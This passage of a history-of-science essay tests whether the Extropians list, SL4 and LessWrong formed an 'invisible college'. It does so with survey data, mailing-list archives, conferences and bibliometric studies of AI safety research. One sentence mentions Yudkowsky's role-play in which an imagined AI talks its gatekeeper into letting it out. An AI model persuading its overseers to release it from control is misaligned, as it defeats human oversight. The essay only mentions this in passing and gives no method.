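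Even the forum's own surveys cover many people who only read it, whom a study of authors like Crane's would have excluded. Alexander could confirm only that 519 of his 2011 respondents had ever posted on LessWrong, because the rest either had no karma (the score members earn from one another's votes) or skipped the question. In 2023, 42 per cent of respondents said they had never written even a comment, 22 per cent had commented but never written a post, and 23 per cent had written at least one post that reached the front page. Interest in AI was not universal either. Asked in 2011 which catastrophe they feared most, 180 people chose unfriendly AI and 194 chose an engineered pandemic. Alexander was surveying a forum about rationality, and the people who argued about AI were only part of its audience.

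Percentages are a poor guide to whether the forum had a credentialed core. The 6 per cent of respondents with doctorates amounted to 65 people, whereas Crane found only 19 high and medium producers in the whole of her research area. If most of the 65 wrote regularly about AI, they were a learned core with a large lay readership, but if most of them only read the forum, they were just part of its readership. Alexander reported degrees and karma separately, so his summary does not show which was the case.

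The question can be tested because Alexander posted the individual answers as a spreadsheet, after removing 160 people who wanted privacy. One member used the data to compare loosely and closely attached members, judging attachment by karma, time in the community and how much of Yudkowsky's Sequences a person had read. Closely attached members were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the greatest risk. The member did not report results for degrees. Anyone could run the same comparison on them, but it would still measure standing on the forum. The work and education questions in the 2023 and 2024 surveys covered occupation, field and highest degree, but not whether a respondent had published in a journal.

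### What self-selection does to the figures

The people in these samples saw the link and chose to answer, so the samples are not random and the results depend on who tends to reply. Suppose that half of LessWrong's readers had degrees, and that 15 per cent of the graduates replied but only 10 per cent of everyone else. Out of 2,000 readers, 150 graduates and 100 others would fill in the form, and the organiser would report that 60 per cent of members were graduates, which is almost exactly the 2011 figure. With ten times as many readers and the same response rates, the result would still be 60 per cent, so a larger number of responses would not remove the bias.

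Turnout also varied widely, from 3,083 in 2016 to 61 in 2020. Alexander's account of the 2012 survey shows how many willing people a single round could miss. He estimated that of its roughly 1,200 respondents, 500 had also taken the 2011 survey, 300 were new, and 400 had been around in 2011 without taking it. So about four in nine of the respondents who had been members in both years had missed the first survey, and the estimate leaves out members who never answer surveys.

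The number of responses also depended on publicity. In December 2023 the organiser asked various groups to advertise the survey on different days. Mentions on two podcasts on 11 December produced a larger one-day spike in responses than a banner on LessWrong's front page did later that month. Length may have affected who finished. Of the respondents who rated the survey's length, 43 per cent found it too long. Busy professors may be more likely than students to give up, in which case the surveys understate the number of academics. But keen members are more likely to finish, and nobody knows how their education compares with that of the rest. The share of respondents who had read nearly all of the Sequences rose by about ten percentage points between 2016 and 2022, and the organiser guessed that this was because the smaller 2022 survey had mostly reached devoted members.

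Respondents can also choose which questions to answer. In 2023 only 137 of 558 reported an IQ, with an average of 135, and people with high scores have more reason to report them. The degree question is much less prone to this bias, since 548 people answered it.

If graduates were somewhat more willing to reply, a membership that was half graduates could produce a sample that was 60 per cent graduates, as in the example. Self-selection is much less likely to explain the shortage of academics. If half of LessWrong's members in 2011 had been university teachers, they would have had to be less than a twentieth as likely to reply as other members to make up only 4.4 per cent of respondents. The surveys are therefore good evidence that few members taught at universities, but weak evidence of exactly how educated the members were.

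### Education, employment and training

Members of these circles differed least from Crane's scientists in education. Most LessWrong survey respondents had degrees, as did nearly all the prominent members of the older lists. It is fair to call the circles "largely uncredentialed" only if the word means lacking a doctorate, and most professional engineers also lack one.

Employment separates the groups more clearly. A university researcher in the area Crane studied could write about farmers and hybrid corn during working hours. Finney wrote encryption software for a living, and in 2011 more LessWrong respondents worked for private companies (38 per cent) than in universities. These people took part in their spare time. A few others, notably Yudkowsky, were paid to take part, but his salary came from an institute he had helped to found.

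The biggest difference is in how people learned the subject. Newcomers to Crane's area often learned it from a thesis supervisor. Only one of the 1,090 respondents to LessWrong's 2011 survey had found the forum through a class. Another 259 had come from blogs and 196 from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length work of fan fiction that Yudkowsky was publishing online. The novel was still the largest single source in 2023, when 28 per cent named it. Newcomers had the Sequences instead of a supervisor, and 38 per cent of the 2023 respondents had read all or nearly all of them. Shared reading gives people a common vocabulary, much as a graduate seminar does, but nobody checks whether they have understood what they read.

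It is less clear that anyone could have had the right training. Before about 2010 no university offered a degree in AI risk, and related degrees each covered only part of the subject. A doctorate in AI taught people to build the systems of the day. The question of whether a future system would share human values belonged to philosophy, if to any field, and the question of how fast it might overtake the economy arguably belonged to economics. The participants themselves disagreed about what training was relevant, and the 2008 dispute over method between Hanson and Yudkowsky was partly about whether Hanson's training counted.

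Other fields have begun in the same way. Bostrom describes bioethics, which grew up in the 1970s, as the work of theologians, lawyers, doctors and philosophers who lacked a clear method, and he calls much of the early scholarship "underwhelming". Diffusion research in rural sociology began similarly, since Ryan and Gross could hardly have studied a subject they helped to create. The first people in a new field never have credentials in it, so it would be unfair to hold that against the Extropians in particular.

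The founders of those fields did have employers with a use for the work. Farm states paid rural sociologists to find out how to spread better farming methods. Bostrom lists the uses a cynic might see in bioethics, which include training medical students and supplying hospitals with ethics committees. Those needs created jobs before the subject had settled standards. In the 1990s no company or ministry needed an expert on superintelligent machines. The Singularity Institute could later pay a promising reader of the Sequences to work on the problem, but it could not award a doctorate for the result.

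## Message archives and meetings as evidence of ties

Graduate training gives a new researcher a first set of contacts. Members of the Extropians, SL4 and LessWrong mostly made theirs by writing to strangers, and much of what they wrote survives because the lists kept archives. An observer can therefore trace many of their ties without a questionnaire like Crane's.

### What the archives contain

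A LessWrong member used Anthropic's AI model Claude to build a searchable website of the Extropians' messages. The announcement, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, reports that the original archive held about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The messages covered cryonics, Mars, nanotechnology, morality and politics as well as AI. After learning that the list had moved to a new platform, the builder added the later messages, which brought the total to about 256,000 over twenty years.

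A gap of about a year and a half separates the two archives. A member who posted on both lists attributed the move to "technical hiccups" and suspected that most of the frequent posters had continued. Anyone could check this, because the website can show each author's messages. The gap seems to fall in the early 2000s, when SL4 was new, so the archives may be missing part of the movement from one circle to another.

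Some of the dates are also unreliable. One folder in another copy of the archive, titled *Extropians*, holds 1,633 messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' computer clocks were wrong. A study of who took up an idea first would have to correct such errors. The number of authors is approximate too, since a person who changed email address may be counted twice.

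Hardly anything from the Extropians list survives from before July 1996. McFadzean (2002) gave that starting date in *ANNOUNCE* when he moved the old messages to a bulletin board. One exception is a weekly report that a subscriber forwarded to the Cypherpunks, a list for people interested in encryption and privacy. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* (Wilson, 1994) records 24 messages from 21 addresses in a period that began on 23 May 1994, apparently one week, judging by the daily averages.

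SL4's archive starts in 2000 and groups messages by thread, so a reader can usually see which message each one answers. LessWrong is the easiest of the three to study because anyone can use its programming interface to download posts and comments with their authors, dates and scores. Each reply also includes a reference to the comment it answers. None of these archives includes private messages.

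### How many people took part

At Price's limit of about 100 members, each person has 99 others to keep up with, and the group contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs. A group of 2,000 contains almost two million pairs, and nobody can know 1,999 colleagues. Most of the available counts for the circles are well above his limit, though they count different things:

| Group | Number | What the number counts |
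|---|---|---|
| Price's typical college | About 100 | Authors whose papers cite one another |
| Crane's rural sociologists | 147 | Authors in her five groups |
| Extropians, May 1994 | 21 | Addresses that posted in a quiet spell |
| Extropians, from 1996 | About 2,000 | Authors over roughly eight years |
| LessWrong, 2011 | 1,090 | People who answered the survey |
| LessWrong, 2011 | 519 | Respondents who had certainly posted |

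The figure of 2,000 includes people who wrote once and left. The average is 65 messages per author, but it is a poor guide to typical activity when a few people write most of the messages. Under Price's square-root rule, half of a field's papers come from a group equal in size to the square root of the number of authors. If the rule applied to the Extropians' messages, about 45 people would have written 65,000 of them, or one message each every two days for eight years. A keen subscriber could easily do that, and a core of 45 would fit well within Price's limit. However, the rule concerns papers, which take far more effort to write than messages, so only a count of messages by author can show whether the list had such a core.

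That count would be the natural way to apply Crane's second test, on unequal participation, but the 1994 report covers too short a time to help. Three addresses sent two messages each and eighteen sent one. Contributions were less equal when measured by length. Ten writers produced three-quarters of the text, and one long message, apparently from Max More, made up 18 per cent. Wilson forwarded the figures with a joke that the list had gone quiet since a regular called Tim left. If that was even partly true, one person's departure could noticeably reduce the whole list's traffic.

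### Who answered whom

Crane's first test is harder to apply, because it compares members' ties to each other with their ties to outsiders, and an archive of replies records only ties between members. A researcher would have to measure outside ties another way, for example by counting the outsiders whom members cite or discuss. On the Extropians list, these would include Good, and Vinge before he joined the discussion in 1998.

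The website's map arranges the messages by subject, so it shows what the Extropians talked about but not who talked to whom. To map who talked to whom about advanced AI, a researcher would first merge each person's addresses, then pick out the threads on that subject and link the writer of each reply to the person it answers. One reply is a weak sign of a relationship, so it would make sense to count only pairs who had answered each other several times.

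Busy members naturally receive more replies, so the researcher would also need to compare the map with one in which people replied at random. If one member wrote 10 per cent of the messages, random replying would give that member about 10 per cent of the replies. A share of 12 per cent would mean little, but a share of 30 per cent would mean that others sought this person out three times as often as chance predicts. Finally, the researcher would remove the most prolific members and check whether the rest were still connected, which would show whether the network depended on its high producers as Crane's did.

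Even a good map of replies would mix friends with opponents. Hibbard answered Yudkowsky in 2006 because he thought Yudkowsky was wrong, whereas Crane's respondents named people they had learned from or worked with. A researcher would have to read a sample of the messages to tell friends from opponents. Disagreement is still a useful tie, and a group whose members argue with their founder is less likely to be a school.

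### People who moved between the circles

Several people besides Yudkowsky moved from one circle to the next. Hanson went from the Extropians list to Overcoming Bias, where Bostrom and Sandberg also wrote. Hal Finney commented on Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 he published an essay on LessWrong about living with motor neurone disease. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who still hosts a copy of the Extropians archive, went on to SL4 and then wrote extensively about decision theory on LessWrong. David McFadzean, who announced the Extropians' bulletin board in April 2002, that July became the second gatekeeper to let out Yudkowsky's imaginary AI.

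Lists of famous members exaggerate this overlap. *A double feature on the Extropians* names Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson alongside Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology. This does not show that Minsky talked much with Yudkowsky or even posted often. Many regulars also moved on to other things. In a comment that Roots of Progress published, one of the Extropy Institute's founders, evidently More, recalls that he ran the leading cryonics organisation for a decade and that Finney and several other Extropians "created Bitcoin", though the Bitcoin claim remains unproven.

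Even if fifty people had been active in all three circles, they would have made up only 2.5 per cent of the Extropians' 2,000 authors. Such a small overlap would not count against the idea of a college, since Crane's research area also had few lasting members. But the continuity from SL4 to LessWrong owes a great deal to their founder, Yudkowsky. Hanson, Finney and Dai also link the circles, but without Yudkowsky the network of people who moved between them would probably be much thinner.

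### Biochemists who shared memos by post

Biochemists had something like a mailing list before email existed. In February 1961 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began copying scientists' memos and mailing them to everyone in the same Information Exchange Group. According to Heenan and Weeks's *Informal Communication Among Scientists* (1971), a chairman, usually a leading scientist in the area, chose the first members, and others joined by nomination or application. Members had to be doing research in the area. They could send in anything from a finished paper to a complaint, and the NIH copied it without review or editing. Under the rules, each memo was a personal communication, and its author deserved credit if a question of priority arose.

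The first group worked on how cells extract energy from food. It had 32 members at the start, 224 after three years and 735 when the scheme closed in February 1967, so it passed Price's figure of 100 within three years. By the time the scheme closed, its seven groups had 3,663 members in 46 countries and had circulated 2,561 memos in total, fewer than one per member. The average author on the Extropians list wrote about eight messages a year, although a memo was usually a whole paper and an email might be two lines long.

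Price and Donald Beaver studied the first group in "Collaboration in an Invisible College", published in 1966. They counted the memos each person had signed and noted who had signed them together. They found a small core of very active researchers and a large floating population who appeared as co-authors once or twice and did not appear again. The people who wrote the most also collaborated the most, and the most prolific author had by far the most collaborators. The paper became a chapter in the 1986 edition of Price's *Little Science, Big Science*, which did not credit Beaver. Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, pointed out the omission in a message to colleagues (2005).

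This finding means that a group of several hundred can exceed Price's limit and still contain a college, if a core of manageable size does most of the group's work. The Extropians' 2,000 authors therefore do not rule out a college. But Price and Beaver identified their core through joint papers. Two people can exchange emails for years without producing anything together, so a core of frequent posters would be weaker evidence of a college than a core of frequent collaborators.

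The memos also show little conversation. About 90 per cent of the first group's memos were preprints of papers that journals later published, and Heenan and Weeks concluded that the group had never really tried out the informal exchange its chairman had wanted. Cobb (2017), in *The prehistory of biology preprints*, likewise found that the scheme made communication faster but saw no evidence that it led to more debate. The email lists carried more debate, as the Extropians' exchange over Vinge's claim shows, and a subscriber could answer a message within minutes.

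The NIH groups also depended on journals in a way that the Extropians and most SL4 subscribers did not. The NIH decided to close the scheme after several biochemical and immunological journals refused to print papers that had already circulated as memos. Members needed journal articles for their careers, so few would risk having their papers refused. Only the interferon group carried on, with about 250 members, until at least the late 1970s.

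### Academic mailing lists

The sociologist Uwe Matzat studied what researchers gained from mailing lists and newsgroups once email was common. Matzat (1998) set out the main predictions in *Science Communication and Internet Discussion Groups*. Enthusiasts thought the groups would give everybody access to invisible colleges, which had been open only to a small minority of famous researchers. Others expected the largest benefits to go to researchers on the margins, who had the fewest contacts. Most scientists doubted that the groups were of any use. Matzat surveyed Dutch and English scientists in eight disciplines to test these views.

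Matzat published the main results in the journal *Social Networks* in 2004. He looked at three kinds of contact, which he names in *Studies on email use and collaboration* as "weak contacts, exchange of papers, collaboration contacts". Weak contacts are acquaintances who are not close colleagues. He found that the lists helped researchers form weak contacts and gain some social capital, the help and information people can get through those they know. He found no convincing evidence that the lists produced many new collaborations.

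The circles seem to show much the same pattern as the scientists Matzat studied. People who had never met became acquainted, and Yudkowsky sent drafts to SL4 for comment, but subscribers wrote few papers together. Matzat's scientists, however, already had colleagues at work and did not need a mailing list to find a co-author. An Extropian who wanted to discuss superintelligence in 1998 probably had nobody nearby to talk to. The lists may therefore have mattered more to the Extropians than to university researchers, and Matzat's results cannot rule this out.

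Matzat also asked why people answer strangers' questions in public. In *The embeddedness of academic online groups in offline social networks* he tested whether researchers do so to gain a reputation among colleagues who matter to them elsewhere, and found some support for this in data on 49 academic lists. *The social embeddedness of academic online groups as a norm generating structure* (2004) combined a survey with observations of researchers' behaviour on about fifty lists. It found that ties outside the list strengthened the expectation that members should help one another, which in turn affected how they answered.

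If Matzat is right, an email list works best when its members also know one another outside it. University researchers usually do, because they meet at conferences and referee one another's papers. Most subscribers to the Extropians list did not share a profession in which posting a good answer could help them. LessWrong partly replaced that professional reward with karma, and its most promising contributors could hope for a job at the Singularity Institute.

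### Whether a public list makes a college unnecessary

In Crane's account, well-placed scientists hear of new work first. A mailing list seems to remove that advantage and make personal ties matter much less, because every subscriber receives every message at the same time. On this argument, an open list does the job of an invisible college, so there is no reason for one to form inside it.

The biochemists' experience partly supports this. When the NIH surveyed the interferon group in 1965, 120 of its 150 members replied. Half of them said that news reached them six to twelve months sooner than before, and 83 per cent felt much better informed. Heenan and Weeks thought little of these surveys because the questions were worded to suggest the expected answer. But the time saving is plausible, since memos did not have to wait for journal publication, and members on the margins presumably gained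 the most.

Some well-connected scientists were much less keen. The molecular biologist Francis Crick refused to join in 1961, complaining of "far too much careless and rapid communication already", although he had spent years sending informal papers to a private network called the RNA Tie Club. Sydney Brenner, also a molecular biologist, replied that existing informal contacts were enough. Crick later softened, and by 1965 he was proposing members for a new group on the genetic code. He also sent it his wobble hypothesis, an important idea about how cells read that code. People at the centre of a field will evidently use a public channel when it suits them, while keeping their private ones.

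Barjak (2006), in *The Role of the Internet in Informal Scholarly Communication*, found something similar among scientists in seven European countries and five disciplines. More productive scientists used the internet more for informal communication, but the most productive used it less than the general trend would predict. They may already have had enough contacts, and they may also have been short of time.

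The argument also assumes that people read what they receive. The Extropians' 130,000 messages over eight years come to about 45 a day. At two minutes each, they would take an hour and a half to read, and few people with a job can spare that. The biochemists received far fewer memos and still complained of too many. A subscriber has an advantage if a friend can tell them which messages are worth reading. Price's colleges existed largely to cope with this kind of overload, and an open list can make it worse. The argument is stronger for a list as quiet as the Extropians' was in May 1994, when reading the three or four messages a day would have taken a few minutes.

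Scientists also get more than news from one another. When members of the interferon group chose from a list of ways the exchange had sped up their work, only 12 per cent picked useful comments on a manuscript before publication. People can announce a finished idea on a mailing list, but they often prefer to show a half-formed one to somebody they trust. They also tend to keep frank opinions of a colleague's work, and offers of jobs or money, off public forums.

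Message archives miss ties that form in private, so they undercount strong relationships by an amount that is impossible to determine. In 2009 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, came across Yudkowsky's essays online, wrote to him and arranged to meet him in California. Tallinn became one of the main donors to Yudkowsky's institute, but a map of public replies would not show this tie because their correspondence and meeting were private.

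Some members also worked together, so they could talk every day about ideas that other subscribers read in emails. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025), a second-hand summary of a former list administrator's memories, says that the administrator worked with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, at Peter Voss's AI company a2i2 from 2001 to 2003. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Sandberg joined him there.

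### Conferences and workshops

The circles held meetings from early on, and these might have served as their version of Price's circuit. The Extropy Institute held five conferences in California between 1994 and 2001. The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University spoke at the first, so the Extropians already had some contact with academic AI. But five conferences in seven years were too few to make a circuit, and subscribers in Europe or Australia would have found them expensive to attend.

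The Singularity Institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006 and repeated it every year until 2012. The summits were public lectures to audiences of hundreds or more, so the broadcast argument applies to the talks as it does to a mailing list, but not to the conversations around them. Legg and Demis Hassabis, who were then starting DeepMind, spoke at the 2010 summit and used the visit to meet the investor Peter Thiel, one of the institute's donors. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers.

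Small workshops come closest to Price's description, because people went to them to work. In November 2012 the institute brought Yudkowsky together with Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász to work on the logical problem of how a system of reasoning can describe its own beliefs without contradicting itself. The four turned the result into a joint paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", and the institute later held many more workshops of this kind. Matzat had looked for collaborations that began on mailing lists and found little. Here a collaboration did form among people around LessWrong, but it required a funded week of working together in person.

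In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, invited about eighty people to a private conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Eighty is close to Price's figure for an entire college. Six of the eleven prominent members of the circles described earlier were there (Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg, Vinge, Hibbard and Yudkowsky), along with Legg, Hassabis and leading academic AI researchers such as Stuart Russell. All of the six except Hibbard had been involved with the Extropians list more than sixteen years earlier.

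The guest list of the Puerto Rico conference is better evidence of an invisible college than anything in the archives, because busy scientists do not usually travel to meet people they don't take seriously. However, the organisers chose the guests, and a list from 2015 cannot show that the same people formed a college in 1998. The conference probably created many of the ties between the circles and the professors. Shortly afterwards Elon Musk, who had also attended, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on AI safety. Much of the money went to university researchers, including Russell and Bostrom, who now had the kind of funding that Price's scientists had taken for granted.

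## Counts of publications and citations

The grants that followed the Puerto Rico conference paid university researchers to write papers about AI safety. Crane's method depends on papers, and until then members of the three circles had written few. Anyone who applies the method to the Extropians, SL4 or LessWrong has to count something else, and the result depends heavily on what they count.

### Why the method needs papers

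Crane used papers to decide who belonged to a research area and to rank its members. Citation studies also use the papers' references, because an author who cites a paper has probably read it, or at least knows of it. Without papers, an analyst has no list of members to start from and no obvious way to rank them.

Papers suit this purpose because they have named authors, a date and a list of sources, and usually an editor has agreed that they add something. In a passage that Chubin quotes, Price argued that the scientific paper is a social device that scientists kept using to protect their "intellectual property", meaning their claim to an idea. On this view, a count of papers is a count of claims, and a reference acknowledges someone else's earlier claim.

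Price knew that scientists do not always give credit fairly. He mentioned some who prefer to cite themselves, their friends or powerful colleagues, and others who finish a paper and then add a dozen references "for decoration". He took "a rosy view" and assumed that these habits did not distort the whole picture much. An email list has no settled practice of giving credit, so there is no basis for making the same assumption about it.

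### Emails and posts as units

Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences as several hundred blog posts, which his institute published as a single electronic book in 2015, so a count of his publications could include them as one item or as more than three hundred. On SL4, a one-line joke counts as one email, and so does the June 2006 message that announced his two draft papers. An analyst could count words instead, but that would favor long-winded writers.

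References are just as hard to identify. Subscribers to an email list usually quoted a few lines of the message they were answering, or mentioned a regular by first name and expected everyone to know the argument. Software can match the quoted lines to their source, but it will miss most of the names. LessWrong is easier because its writers use hyperlinks and the site lists the later posts that link to each post, which is the closest thing the circles have to a citation index. A link can lead to an argument the writer relies on, but also to a definition, a joke or the writer's own earlier post, and many links to websites of the 1990s no longer work.

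LessWrong's karma is an imperfect substitute for citation counts as a measure of esteem. Votes from members who already have a lot of karma count for more, so a post's score partly measures what established members like. Citations also favour the famous, but they take more effort, since an author has to write a paper to cite anyone, while a vote takes one click.

The standard citation databases index journals, conference proceedings and some preprints, but not the archives of email lists. If a paper cites an SL4 message, the database has no record to attach the citation to, and the message's author gets no credit.

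### Research kept private

Some of the research never appeared in any form. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that it would keep most of its new results inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares, its director at the time, said that some results might help other people to build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask whether each idea was safe to publish.

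If a researcher at the institute had published five papers by 2018 and then worked full time on the same problem for two years without publishing, Crane's categories would class this person as a defector who had left the area. A count of papers does not show whether someone who stopped publishing is still working on the problem.

In December 2020 the institute reported that the research it had been keeping private had largely failed, so the missing papers may not have been important. But people on a failed project still talk to one another every day, and Crane asked about that kind of contact in her questionnaire. The scientists Price studied sent preprints to colleagues elsewhere, whereas the institute kept many of its results even from sympathetic outsiders. Its staff may have become closer to one another and less connected to everyone else.

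### Price's square-root rule

Price's rule needs only a count of authors and a count of items, so it is easy to try on posts. In *Price and Rousseau*, a message to a mailing list for citation researchers, Rousseau (2002) quotes the rule from a textbook he wrote with Leo Egghe and relates it to invisible colleges, which he describes as the elites of their fields. But he considers the rule "too simple" and cites two studies against it, one of them a 1976 article that Price co-wrote.

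The square root of 147 is 12.1, so the rule predicts that 12 of Crane's authors wrote half of the papers in her area. Those 12 would be the eight high producers and four of the twenty people who had written 4 to 10 papers. Crane's bands are wide, but they allow a rough check. To favour the rule as much as possible, suppose that everyone with fewer than four papers had written only one, that the best four in the middle band had written ten each, and that the other sixteen had written four each. The 135 people outside the top 12 would then have written 119 + 64 = 183 papers. The four from the middle band would have written 40, so for the top 12 to match that total, the eight high producers would have needed 143 papers, or about 18 each.

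More realistically, if people in the middle band wrote seven papers each and those below it averaged 1.5, the eight would have needed about 33 each. That is a lot to write about how farmers adopt new methods, so the rule probably exaggerates how much a few people dominated the area.

LessWrong provides a larger test of the rule. Researchers studying how the release of ChatGPT affected the forum collected the posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment" from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023. They found 901 posts by 454 authors, an average of about two each. The square root of 454 is 21.3, so under the rule 21 people should have written about 450 posts. Each of the other 433 authors wrote at least one post, so the 21 can have written at most 901 − 433 = 468, or 52 per cent of the total. The rule could therefore hold only if nearly everyone else posted exactly once.

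Lotka's law, an older rule, gives a more believable estimate. It states that the number of authors who write n papers is proportional to 1/n², so a quarter as many people write two papers as write one, and a ninth as many write three. For 454 authors, this gives about 290 people with one post, 73 with two, 32 with three, and so on down to two people with twelve. If nobody wrote more than twelve, the posts add up to 900, almost exactly the real total. The 21 most prolific authors would then have written nearly 190 posts, about a fifth of the total. A few regulars probably wrote more than twelve posts in two years, so the true share of the top 21 is likely to be higher, but well short of half.

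Crane's eight high producers were 5 per cent of her authors, about the same proportion as LessWrong's 21 of 454. If these high producers averaged 20 papers each, and the others wrote as much as in the realistic example, the eight wrote about a third of the total. On these estimates, LessWrong's discussion of AI risk was no more dominated by a few people than rural sociology was, and perhaps less. The comparison makes rural sociology look more concentrated, because the people who stay in an area pull further ahead the longer it lasts, and the LessWrong figures cover only two years.

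One of the sample's published figures does not fit this pattern. The researchers sorted the posts into those about distant catastrophes, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence, and those about the misuse of existing systems. At the loosest setting, 94 per cent of authors had written posts of both kinds. Taken literally, this means that 427 people wrote at least two posts each. With at least one post from each remaining author, that accounts for 881 of the 901 posts, which leaves too few for a prolific core. The percentage probably excludes people who posted only once. Among the posts that clearly belonged to one kind, the overlap was 2.3 per cent. The same authors can therefore look like one research area or two, depending on how strict the sorting is.

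The result also depends on what is counted. The same posts drew 12,768 comments from 1,622 people, and the table applies the rule to these comments and to the Extropians' messages. Its last column shows the largest share the core could have written if everyone else had written one item each.

| Collection | Authors | Items | Items per author | Core predicted by the rule | Largest possible share |
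|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong posts, 2021–2023 | 454 | 901 | 2.0 | 21 | 52% |
| LessWrong comments on them | 1,622 | 12,768 | 7.9 | 40 | 88% |
| Extropians messages, from 1996 | About 2,000 | About 130,000 | 65 | 45 | 98% |

Each of the 40 leading commenters would have needed to write about 160 comments in two years, or three a fortnight, which a keen member could easily do. The rule may therefore hold for comments, though it almost certainly fails for posts. An analyst looking for the forum's core would find 21 people by counting posts or 40 by counting comments, and the 21 need not be among the 40. Moderators review newcomers' first posts, so neither figure includes anyone they turned away.

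### Studies of the AI safety literature

Bibliometric studies, which analyse publications statistically, have little material from before the mid-2010s. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) counts AI safety publications by year and finds increasing growth since 2016, eighteen years after the Extropians discussed Vinge's claim. It attributes this growth partly to the spread of deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. It also maps the terms that occur together in abstracts. Like the map of the Extropians' messages, this map shows subjects and not contacts between people.

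*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2022) covers 707 preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. Including the forum made a large difference, since about half of the alignment researchers who answered a survey that year called it their main place for sharing research. The data end before the release of ChatGPT, so they describe a much smaller field than today's.

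Most of these researchers had written fewer than five articles, and six had written more than 60 each. Together the six must have written more than 360 articles, about an eighth of the total, or slightly fewer if they wrote some together. This resembles Crane's mixture of many casual contributors and a few persistent ones. But the count gives a short forum post the same weight as a long paper, so the six may simply have been the people who found posts easiest to write.

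Kirchner and colleagues also sorted the articles by subject. They used a language model to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar subjects, and a program then divided the articles into five groups. One group, on the conceptual foundations of alignment, contained most of the field's early influential work. Most of its articles had appeared on the Alignment Forum, and output was more unequal there than in any other group. Its texts were also distinct from the more applied research. A small circle that developed its own ideas would produce this pattern, but so would a few people working alone on abstract questions, because the method measures similarity between texts, not contact between authors.

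In the first version of the study's data, the number of preprints fell after 2020. The researchers traced the fall to their sources, which were mostly lists of papers that other people had compiled by about 2020. They trained a program to recognise alignment papers, searched for more of them, and found rapid growth. An out-of-date bibliography can therefore produce the levelling-off that Crane's logistic curve predicts. Hagstrom made a separate objection, that other curves fitted her graphs equally well. The researchers also warned that some important topics may have left no documents, because those working on them thought the information too dangerous to share.

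Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, took the opposite approach and used only the proceedings of 12 conferences. They started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 and selected those that contained at least one of 114 keywords on AI safety or 102 on AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias. A language model then judged whether each paper was relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors, of whom 4,564 had written two or more of them. The other 78 per cent correspond roughly to Crane's transients, though some may have just entered the field.

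Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together. They used joint papers rather than citations because co-authors have certainly worked with each other, while a citation is an ambiguous sign of influence. They report that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. But more than half of the 4,564 repeat authors had written on both subjects, so the division is less sharp than it appears from the collaborations alone.

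Their results on the best-connected authors are the most relevant to Crane's account. The top 1 per cent, about 46 people, lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the safety and ethics communities. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, this share fell to zero, and they concluded that contact between the two communities depends on a handful of people. The test is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing 100 people takes out nearly all of the original 46, and the share also fell to zero in their randomised networks. The 58 per cent is well above the 38 per cent they found in a network with random links, but not far above the 53 per cent they found when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random.

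Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they leave out journals, company reports, preprints and the work before 2020 that shaped both communities. Their data also exclude forum posts. Their study comes close to describing a research area as Crane understood it, with authors, papers and working relationships. But it cannot show whether LessWrong ever held such an area together, because forum regulars appear in the data only once they have published at one of the conferences.

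*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference paper by sociologists presented on 9 August 2026, maps collaborations in a set of AI safety publications and describes AI safety as a "space between fields". It finds that individual researchers with "hybrid credentials" link universities to for-profit companies. The published abstract gives no figures, and the sociologists chose the publications deliberately rather than at random, so the pattern may partly reflect their choice. If the pattern holds, the connectors in AI safety are people with standing in two kinds of institution, whereas in the area Crane studied they were the people who published most. The closest equivalent on SL4 was probably Ben Goertzel, who had a doctorate and a small AI company.

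### Citations that came later

Informal texts sometimes receive citations late, and a defender of the label could argue that this happened to the three circles' texts. Researchers now cite LessWrong. The reference list of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) includes forum posts and even a "shortform" entry (a note shorter than an ordinary post), alongside company blogs and a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a LessWrong post published only five months earlier.

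Price noticed that scientists writing new papers strongly prefer to cite recent ones, and he put the half-life of this preference at two or three years. This quick exchange produced the clumps of papers that he associated with invisible colleges. A paper of April 2026 that cites a post of November 2025 fits his description well, so the forum may now serve some of the purpose that preprints served for his scientists. But this is evidence only about 2025 and 2026. A paper that first cites an Extropians message twenty years after it was sent falls outside the exchange Price described.

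Later papers also tend not to cite the early texts. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so they accept that people from the circles were among its founders. But they cite a 2014 book and a talk by Bostrom, and a book that Yudkowsky published with Soares in 2025. In a citation index, Yudkowsky's contribution would therefore appear to begin a quarter of a century after SL4 did. He probably loses little credit, but the subscribers who argued with him in those years get none.

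Writers sometimes use an idea without citing its source. The keywords that Roytburg and Miller used to find safety papers include "tool AI", the kind of system that Karnofsky contrasted with goal-seeking agents in his LessWrong post of 2012. The sociologist Robert Merton called it "obliteration by incorporation" when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop naming its source. Counting citations then underestimates influence, but counting words would overestimate it, because a writer may pick up a term without having read, or even heard of, the person who popularised it.

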